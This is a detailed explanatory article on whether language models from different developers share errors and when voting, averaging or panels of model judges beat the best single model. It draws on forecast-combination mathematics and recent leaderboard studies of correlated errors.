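# Do language models from different developers make different mistakes, and does combining them beat the best single model?

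## What it takes for several models to beat the best one

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Developers of these models include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their models answer questions on almost any subject, but all of them sometimes give wrong answers, so people who need a reliable answer often ask two or three models the same question. Engineers automate this, for instance when a panel of models grades another model's work, or when a forecaster averages the probabilities that several models give for an election result.

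An ensemble is a set of models together with a rule for combining their outputs. The idea that advisers who go wrong on different occasions can correct one another is older than computing. Mathematicians and economists worked out long ago when this is true, first for juries and later for economic forecasts and small neural networks, and their results apply to language models almost unchanged. An ensemble can easily do better than its average member, but beating its best member is much harder, and someone who can use the best member alone has no reason to use an ensemble that does worse.

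### Why a model misses a question

Whether a second model is likely to help depends on why the first one went wrong.

Most models choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Users can often correct these chance errors by asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer, without needing a model from another developer.

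A blind spot is a kind of question that a model repeatedly gets wrong in the same direction, so asking again doesn't help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives an example from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. About half of the errors on those items were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the right verdict for only 16.5% of the whole set. The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, came from seven developers, so changing developers would not have helped here either.

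A small model may fail at most competition mathematics because it lacks general ability, without leaning towards any particular wrong answer. If a stronger model misses questions 1 and 2 and a weaker one misses questions 1 to 4, the two make different mistakes, but the weaker one can't help because it also misses questions 1 and 2. A second model is useful only if it correctly answers some questions that the better model gets wrong.

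Some models also tend to decline questions on topics such as medicine or law, or whenever they are unsure. Many tests count a refusal as an error, so a cautious model seems to lack knowledge when it is only following a policy, and two cautious models seem to share the same gap. The difference matters in a vote because a confident error adds a vote for a wrong answer and a refusal doesn't.

A model's apparent mistakes can also be grading errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first scored a large pool of models with a program that misread wordy answers. When he replaced the program, the measured accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick changed by 26 percentage points, and the average model's changed by 5. A comparison of developers using the first scores would have shown a large weakness in Meta's model that was mostly due to how its answers were formatted.

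A tester who asks each question only once can't tell a model's blind spots from bad luck. To establish a blind spot, the tester has to ask the same question several times and in several wordings, compare the model with others of about the same overall accuracy, count refusals separately and check the grading.

### Ways of combining, and what they presuppose

A vote returns the answer that most models give. A router picks one model to answer each question. In merging, one model writes a new answer from the answers of several, as in mixture-of-agents. Averaging takes the mean of numerical answers, usually probabilities. In a debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, often with a vote at the end.

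Votes and routers can only return an answer that some model in the pool gave. Chen therefore puts the ceiling on their accuracy at one minus the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A debate, or a model that merges the others' answers, can in principle reach an answer that no model gave at the start.

The case for using any of these methods breaks down into five premises.

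1. The models fail on different questions, and the better model is not always the one that is right.
2. The differences are regular, so that someone can learn which model to trust on which kind of question, or else irregular enough to cancel out in a vote or an average.
3. Some rule turns the differences into better answers without knowing the right answers beforehand.
4. Where the models discuss the question, the discussion does not erase the differences before the rule can use them.
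5. The gain exceeds what the best single model, chosen in advance, would give for the same money.

Each premise can hold while a later one fails. Two models may fail on different questions, but in a pattern that no router can predict. Three models may disagree usefully at the start of a debate, then all adopt the answer of the most confident one by the end. Not every method needs all five premises in the same form. A router depends on the regularity in the second premise, while a vote depends mostly on errors cancelling out. The fourth premise applies only when the models see one another's work.

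### Better than what?

The fifth premise contains a comparison, and researchers have not always made the same one. At least four are in use.

The easiest comparison for an ensemble to win is with its average member. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues, who proposed panels of model judges in 2024, compared their panel with the average individual judge, and that panels tend to win this comparison because their members' individual quirks cancel out. In Kohli's own test on the sentence task, the nine judges agreed with the human majority on about 67.5% of items on average, and their vote did so on 72.0%, a gain of about 4.5 points. But someone buying a single judge can try to pick the best one.

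A stricter comparison is with the best member in hindsight, meaning the model that scored highest on the test questions themselves. Kohli's best judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%, which shrinks the panel's gain to 0.2 points, within the noise. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same standard in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, where they test whether weaker forecasters of real events can together match the one that did best on the test questions. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the top score is partly luck. If ten models are each right 80% of the time in the long run, with independent errors, and are tested on 100 questions, the top score will average about 86% by chance alone. Chen also selects his single best model on the test questions, and notes that this makes the possible gain from combining look smaller than it is.

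Users have to choose a model in advance, based on earlier questions or published scores. Economists have long distinguished the "ex ante best" model, which looks best before the outcomes are known, from the one that turns out to be best. *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) reports that combined forecasts have often done better on average than the ex ante best individual model. An ensemble can beat that model and still lose to the one that turns out to be best, because the model that looked best last year may not be the best this year. Part of the ensemble's benefit is then protection against choosing the wrong model.

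The last comparison is between an ensemble and repeated answers from the best single model at the same cost. Asking three models costs roughly three times as much as asking one, if their prices are similar, and the same money would buy three answers from the best of them. Repeated sampling removes many of a model's random errors but none of its blind spots. To be worth using, an ensemble of different developers' models has to do better than this, which it can do mainly by correcting blind spots. Chen includes a baseline of repeated answers from a single model at matched cost. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, hold the number of forecasts fixed and ask which models should supply them. They argue for mixing models because a second forecast from the same model follows the first so closely that it adds only a fraction of the information that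 a different, equally skilled model would add. They acknowledge that they ignore price differences between models, so the same number of forecasts may not cost the same amount.

The strength of a claim that "the ensemble beat the best model" therefore depends on the comparison. The claim is strong if the researcher chose the best model in hindsight, but weaker than it sounds if that model answered once and the ensemble answered nine times.

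### What a vote can and cannot do

Suppose three models answer ten yes/no questions and each gets eight right. If no two models miss the same question, at least two are right on every question, so a majority vote scores 100%. If all three miss the same two questions, the vote scores 80%, the same as each model alone, but costs three times as much.

The cases between those two are less intuitive. In the table, the error correlation measures how much more often two models are wrong together than they would be by chance. If two models each have error rate e and are both wrong on a share b of the questions, the correlation is (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)). It is 0 when their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always coincide. The last column gives the score of a perfect router, which always picks a model with the right answer if there is one.

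| How the misses fall | Error correlation of each pair | Majority vote | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two models miss the same question | −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| All three miss one question; their other misses differ | 0.375 | 90% | 90% |
| Each pair shares one miss, a different one for each pair | 0.375 | 70% | 100% |
| All three miss the same two questions | 1 | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the majority vote scores lower than any of the models in it. On three questions, two models are wrong and outvote the one that is right. A router that always picked a correct model would score 100% on the same answers, so the models do fail on different questions, and the low score comes from the voting rule.

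The two middle rows also have the same individual accuracies and the same pairwise correlations, yet the vote scores 90% in one and 70% in the other. Average pairwise correlation is a useful warning sign, but it does not determine a vote's score. Chen proves that, in a pool of three or more models, pairwise correlation also does not determine the co-failure rate, which is how often all the models fail at once.

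Voting works better on open-ended questions, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. The result then depends on whether the models give the same wrong answer or only get the same question wrong.

The classical result on majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its original assumptions. There are two options, and every voter picks one. All voters are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. They vote independently, uninfluenced by one another or by anything else they share, and the majority decides. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right increases with the group's size and approaches certainty.

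The average judge in Kohli's panel is right about 68% of the time. On yes/no questions, a majority of three independent voters with that accuracy is right 76% of the time, a majority of nine about 87%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9%. If language models satisfied Condorcet's conditions, the majority vote of a large enough group of mediocre models would almost always be right.

When every vote counts the same, a majority vote can do worse than the best model if the others are much less accurate, even if their errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if the strong model is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84), or if the strong model is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). The vote is therefore right about 79% of the time, eleven points less than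 the strong model alone. For the vote to beat the 90% model, the other two, if equally accurate, would each have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet because it has to hold on each question. According to *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble*, Hansen and Salamon proved a version of the theorem for neural networks in 1990: if the average error rate on a given input is below 50% and the networks err independently, the expected error on that input can fall to zero as the ensemble grows. The same paper adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. The accuracy condition also applies to each input, and a model can score well above 50% on a whole test while scoring far below 50% on one kind of question.

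Suppose the models share a blind spot, so that each is right 84% of the time on three quarters of the questions but only 20% of the time on the remaining quarter. Each model's overall accuracy is again 68%, and within each kind of question the models err independently. A majority vote of nine models is then right about 75% of the time, compared with the 87% that Condorcet's theorem gives when errors are independent across all questions, because the majority is almost always wrong on the hard quarter. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that, as the group grows, the share of wrong majorities approaches the share of situations in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Here that share is a quarter, so even a thousand such models would stay at 75%. A single model with 80% accuracy and no such blind spot would beat their combined vote.

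### How many votes a panel is worth

It helps to have one number for the loss. Let k models each be right with probability p, and let r be the mean error correlation over all pairs. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, that is, how much this share jumps about from question to question:

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

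For n independent voters the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent voters whose vote share would be just as steady:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades, and Kohli credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. As k grows, n approaches an upper limit of 1/r.

| Mean error correlation r | 3 models | 9 models | 100 models | Limit |
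|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation as small as 0.1 reduces a committee of a thousand to the equivalent of about ten independent voters. Kohli measured a mean correlation of 0.391 on the sentence task, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The invented models with the blind spot in the example above have a correlation of 0.35, so nine of them are equivalent to 2.4.

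The formula assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated, and it reflects how steady the vote share is, not how accurate the panel is. In the ten-question table, the two middle rows have the same effective number of votes, 1.7, but their majority scores are twenty points apart. The effective number of votes is therefore a fair summary of how much independent evidence a panel contains, but a poor predictor of its score.

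A user who sees only the answers cannot observe r directly, and agreement among the models is an unreliable substitute for it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers would disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases. Visible disagreement is therefore normal even among accurate, independent advisers. Unanimity looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, but independent voters who all agree are very unlikely to be wrong. If nine such voters, each with 68% accuracy, agree on a yes/no question, they are right 99.9% of the time. Correlated errors make unanimous mistakes more frequent than this calculation allows, so a reader who treats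 nine agreeing models as independent will be too confident.

### What an average can and cannot do

Forecasts need different mathematics because a probability can be more or less wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome across all questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

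For squared errors there is an exact account of what averaging gains, due to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Write fᵢ for the forecast of member i, m for the mean of all the forecasts and y for the outcome. The error of each member splits into two parts, its distance from the mean and the distance of the mean from the outcome:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

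Squaring gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(fᵢ − m)(m − y)

Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because the distances fᵢ − m add up to zero by the definition of a mean. Rearranging what is left gives

(m − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average forecast is never worse than the average member, and it is better whenever the members disagree. This holds on every question, without assuming independence. Krogh and Vedelsby, who were writing about neural networks, proved it for weighted averages too and note that the theory covers any other kind of predictor.

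This does not guarantee that the average will be more accurate than the best member. For example, if one model gives an event a probability of 0.6, another gives 0.9, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average forecast is 0.75, and its squared error is 0.0625. That is lower than the mean error by 0.0225, which equals the spread, but much higher than the better model's error of 0.01.

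On a single yes/no event, an average of probabilities cannot beat the best forecast, because every forecast lies on the same side of the outcome and the average falls between the best and the worst. The average can only beat its best member over a series of questions, and only if different models are better on different questions. For example, suppose two models give 90% and 60% to an event that happens, then swap forecasts on a second event that also happens. Each model has a Brier score of 0.085 over the two events, while their average scores 0.0625, which is better. In general, the average beats the best member when the variance of the models' forecasts, averaged over the questions, is larger than the gap between the members' mean error and the best member's error. Averaging therefore has little room to improve on a model that is better on nearly every question.

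Anyone can compute the spread before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to find the inputs on which an ensemble was likely to be wrong, since a large spread guarantees a large average error among the members. But the spread can also be small when the members' errors are large. If all the members share a strong bias, they produce nearly the same forecasts, so the spread is small and subtracting it leaves the ensemble's error close to that of its average member.

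The identity takes the weights as given. Whether a weaker forecaster deserves any weight at all is a question that the economists Bates and Granger answered in 1969, for pairs of forecasts; according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger groups five years later. Bates and Granger assumed that both forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the better forecaster's errors and s₂ the larger standard deviation of the weaker one's, and let r now stand for the correlation between the errors themselves. If the weaker forecaster gets weight w and the better one 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

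(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂

Begin with all the weight on the better forecaster and move a very small amount to the weaker one. The variance then changes at the rate 2r s₁s₂ − 2s₁². It falls only if this is negative, and dividing by 2s₁s₂ gives the condition:

r < s₁/s₂

The weaker forecaster gets a positive weight only if the correlation r between the two forecasters' errors is below s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the better and weaker forecasters' errors. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) restates this result and gives the weaker forecaster's variance-minimising weight as (s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

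With error spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, the threshold correlation is 0.75. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weaker forecaster should get 36% of the weight, and the variance drops from 0.09 for the better forecaster alone to 0.058. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker forecaster should get 23%, and the variance is 0.083, a modest gain. At 0.75, the weaker forecaster adds nothing. Above that, its best weight is negative, which moves the combined forecast past the better one, away from the weaker one. Radchenko and colleagues explain that two forecasts with highly correlated errors usually miss on the same side, so the one that misses by more shows which way to correct the other.

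These gains come from the best possible weights. For the same pair at a correlation of 0.5, a plain average, which weights both equally, has a variance of 0.0925, slightly worse than the better forecaster alone. The plain average beats the better forecaster only when the correlation is below about 0.46. Between 0.46 and 0.75, adding the weaker forecaster still reduces the variance with the best weights but increases it with equal weights.

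If the two forecasters are equally good, the ratio is 1, and combining them can help whenever the correlation is less than perfect. The university notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that the best weights are then a half each, whatever the correlation. Averaging is therefore safest when the forecasters are about equally good. The vote with one strong and two weak members went wrong for much the same reason.

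The error spreads and the correlation have to be estimated from past questions. Radchenko and colleagues show that when two forecasters are similar in quality and highly correlated, a small error in these estimates can greatly change the optimal weights. Timmermann reports that simple combinations that ignore the correlations often do better than elaborate attempts to estimate the ideal weights. Developers replace their language models within months, so each model has only a short record to estimate from. Weighting also can't remove a bias that the forecasters share. If both give probabilities that are ten points too high for a certain kind of event, every average of the two will also be ten points too high.

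## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

The first premise is that models fail on different questions. Counting how often two models give the same answer doesn't test this, because accurate models mostly agree by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with independent errors are both right on 81% of questions if each has 90% accuracy, but on only 25% if each has 50% accuracy. The more accurate pair agrees far more often, even though its errors are no more correlated.

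Researchers avoid this problem by looking only at errors or by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. They still have to decide what counts as the same mistake, since two models can miss the same question but give different wrong answers. Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap and the scores on four measures for each.

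| Questions both miss | Same wrong answer on | Error correlation | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA | Shared wrong answers, as a share of questions that at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.375 | 60% | 0.31 | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |

Kohli uses the error correlation, which depends only on how often both models miss a question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often the wrong answers match among the questions both models miss. In the first row, the wrong answers always match, even though the two models miss the same questions no more often than expected by chance.

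CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, is the measure that Goel and colleagues propose:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options. If the models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the right answer and every question has k options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1). Independent models have a CAPA of 0. Agreement on right answers also counts, so the third row has the highest CAPA even though its models never give the same wrong answer.

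The last column is the raw measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), before correction for chance. A vote suffers most when models fail together and choose the same wrong option. Of the four measures, only this one requires both for a high value.

### What two leaderboards show

Kim and colleagues took their main data from two public leaderboards, which store every model's answer to every question. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models developers publish for anyone to run. It provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. Those models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

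When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Some matches are easy to explain, as when Meta built one model on top of another. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

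In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and measured how far each model's scores differed from theirs. These differences were strongly correlated between models, at about 0.65 for a typical pair.

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression over all pairs of models to see which pairs make the most similar mistakes. The first row of the table gives the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and the other rows show how much each factor adds. For the résumés, "agreement" means the correlation between the two models' departures, and "accuracy" means how closely a model's scores follow the human ones.

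| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average models, different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |

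On HELM, the leaderboard with the best-known commercial models, two models from different companies should give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The figure is 60% for two models of average accuracy, and coming from the same company adds only two points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company and architecture has a larger effect than accuracy. It adds 14 points, while high accuracy in both models adds five. So someone who buys two leading commercial models from different developers gets less variety in their mistakes than they might expect.

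The standard errors in these regressions are tiny, partly because 349 models make 60,726 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because one unusual model affects all 348 pairs that include it. Tieman and Markou, whose pairs have the same problem, draw random samples of models instead of pairs, and their margins of error are much wider.

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as accuracy rises. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with up to ten options per question, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. This result adds less support than independent data would, because it came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as the other study's data. Both studies predate the models of 2026.

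### When one model grades another

Shared errors distort grades when a judge model uses its own answers as the answer key. The judge gives credit for every wrong answer it shares with the model under test, and denies credit wherever that model is right and the judge is wrong. The grade is too high by the number of shared wrong answers minus the number of right answers denied credit.

Suppose the judge misses 20 of 100 questions and the other model misses 40, including 18 of the judge's 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 11 of those 18, the judge wrongly credits 11 answers and wrongly rejects 2, so the model's grade is 69% when its accuracy is 60%. If the errors were independent, the model would be right on 12 of the judge's 20 misses. The judge would wrongly reject those 12 answers and wrongly credit at most 8, so the grade would be too low.

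Kim and colleagues tested this on the leaderboard data, using the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, marking each answer right or wrong without the answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although those two models scored only 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice versions. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was judging ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Switching to a judge from another developer therefore removes only part of the favouritism.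 They note that their data don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who screen applicants with language models. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. In a second simulation, which used the human ratings, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they all used the newest models. These models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were, but their individual accuracy outweighed this.

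### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how shared errors affect a panel of nine language models acting as judges. Two came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Besides the sentence task (MNLI), he gave them a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a set of stories where the judge picks the likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies to a user. Each test had 1,000 items.

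| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best judge, in hindsight | Simulated vote of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent voters on every test, and it did clearly worse than the best judge on three of the four. The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rate and typical confusions but erred independently of the others. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one.

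The best judge varied by dataset, however. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. Someone who chose Claude in advance would have scored 6.5 points higher than the panel on SNLI but almost 4 points lower on MNLI, where Claude agreed with the human majority on only 68.3% of items.

Adding more judges to this panel helped little. Five judges already had about 90% of the effective votes of all nine. On MNLI, the majority vote improved when Kohli removed any one of six judges, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it by 1.3 points. Changing the wording or making the answers more random barely affected the correlation, while asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

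All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, an answer they all agreed on would almost certainly have been right.

### Are the questions simply hard?

Models with little else in common can still miss the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. This alone gave the previous section's invented models with a blind spot an error correlation of 0.35, close to what Kohli measured.

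*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) tests this explanation on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. It compares two statistical descriptions of the answers. In the first, every question is equally hard and only the models' abilities differ. The second also estimates each question's difficulty. The excess correlation between models is smaller under the second, so part of their apparent similarity comes from the mix of easy and hard questions.

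Kohli's data allow a separate check, because disagreement among the 100 human annotators gives a rough measure of difficulty. He shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, but it would have persisted if difficulty in this sense explained it. He also divided the items into ten levels of difficulty and estimated that difficulty could explain between 13% and 34% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent judges, depending on the test.

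His figures for human annotators support the same conclusion. He simulated ten annotators by drawing ten labels per item at random from the human answers. The draws are independent on any given item, so the simulated annotators' errors can correlate only because some items are harder or more ambiguous than others. The ten were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The formula for effective votes then gives error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, well below the models' 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33.

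The weakness of this evidence is that a question can be easy for people and hard for language models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* instead estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, which creates the opposite problem. If every model fails the same questions because of a shared blind spot, those questions will count as difficult, and correcting for difficulty will remove the blind spot from the measured correlation. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of their trend.

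The reason models make the same mistakes matters when deciding whether to add another model. A model with different training might answer correctly where the others share a blind spot, but a question that is hard for all models needs a more capable one. The reason doesn't matter when deciding whether to poll a given set of models, because the vote fails on the questions they all get wrong either way.

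### Tempting wrong answers

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong option. But the chance levels of Kim and Goel assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, and exam writers try to make some of them plausible. The 42.3% agreement on the Hugging Face questions is what independent models would produce if each question had about 2.4 equally attractive wrong options instead of nine. On HELM, the 60% agreement corresponds to about 1.7 such options instead of three. More accurate models may also choose the same wrong answers more often just because they rule out the implausible options and are left with the same few plausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores both the difficulty of questions and the plausibility of particular wrong answers.

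A model can strongly favour a particular wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine reading-comprehension questions with three options each and removed the passages they referred to. He put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the question too and left only the options, the model still strongly favoured certain options.

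Tieman and Markou correct for tempting wrong options separately for each question. They tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they first estimate how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. They then multiply this by how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions match one another to get a baseline. If a question has one very tempting wrong option, the other models also choose it, which raises the baseline.

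After this correction, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than the baseline predicts, with a typical score of about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. This is the most recent evidence in this group that separately named models fail together. The excess probably comes more from missing the same questions than from choosing the same wrong options. The baseline takes its rate of matching wrong options from the same population of models, so a typical pair can't exceed that rate by much. It also assumes that models err independently at their overall error rates, so it doesn't correct for some questions being harder than others.

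The main aim of Tieman and Markou was to predict which pairs would share errors without testing them on questions with known answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a compression program. Such a program saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them apart. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x and C(xy) for that of both texts joined, the distance is

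(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

They then removed the part of this distance that they could predict from the same texts with their characters shuffled. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text, not just which characters they use.

Models further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks. The partial rank correlation between distance and shared wrong answers, holding accuracy and similarity of meaning constant, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Distance therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after those controls. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The effect looks larger when comparing the extremes, since the corrected score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of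 meaning alone predicted almost none of the variation in shared wrong answers.

The result also depends on the analysis. Before the random-order correction, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared failure, not less. When Tieman and Markou controlled only for accuracy, the estimate was −0.143 using accuracy ranks but −0.026 using the accuracy scores themselves. They did not test whether combining distant models gives better answers, so the measure is at best a rough aid to choosing which models to combine.

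### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same mistake. A small share of such questions can produce a large apparent overlap, especially among accurate models. For example, two models might err independently on a test with ten options per question and a key that is wrong on 5% of the questions. If each model is truly right 60% of the time, their measured error correlation is only about 0.07, and they agree on about 18% of their joint errors. If each is truly right 90% of the time, the correlation is 0.31 and the agreement about 70%, because most of their joint "errors" are right answers. Bad keys could therefore create the pattern that Kim and Goel report, in which more accurate models err more alike, and neither study audited its keys.

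Bradley examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found that every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. All 37 models missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions, with wrong answers that ranged from scattered to nearly unanimous. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley says that most of the labelled answers to the 160 questions are correct, but gives no count for the other 153.

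*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct check on why models share errors. It has small models make rough estimates of quantities, with no answer options to choose from. Errors still correlated at 0.591 between different models, which makes thirty answers from thirty models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause of the shared errors in this task. It is unclear whether the same holds for the exam questions on the leaderboards, since large models get far more of those right.

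### When the truth is a majority opinion

In Kohli's three language tests, the correct answer is whichever one the most annotators chose, out of 100. All nine judges missed 51 of the MNLI items. Of those, 36 were in the third of the items on which annotators disagreed most, and 22 had no label that even half the annotators chose. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same answer as the panel. Some of the shared "mistakes" may therefore be defensible readings that only slightly fewer annotators chose than the official answer.

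But the correlation doesn't depend on such items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The correlation was the highest of the four on RewardBench, which has fixed labels that don't come from a vote of annotators. Kim and colleagues have no comparable check for their résumé ratings. They treat their own hand ratings as the truth but note that such judgements are subjective, so part of the 0.65 correlation may reflect a standard that the models share and the human raters don't.

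None of these studies deals with every objection at once.

| Study | Shared difficulty | Tempting wrong options | Faulty or debatable keys |
|---|---|---|---|
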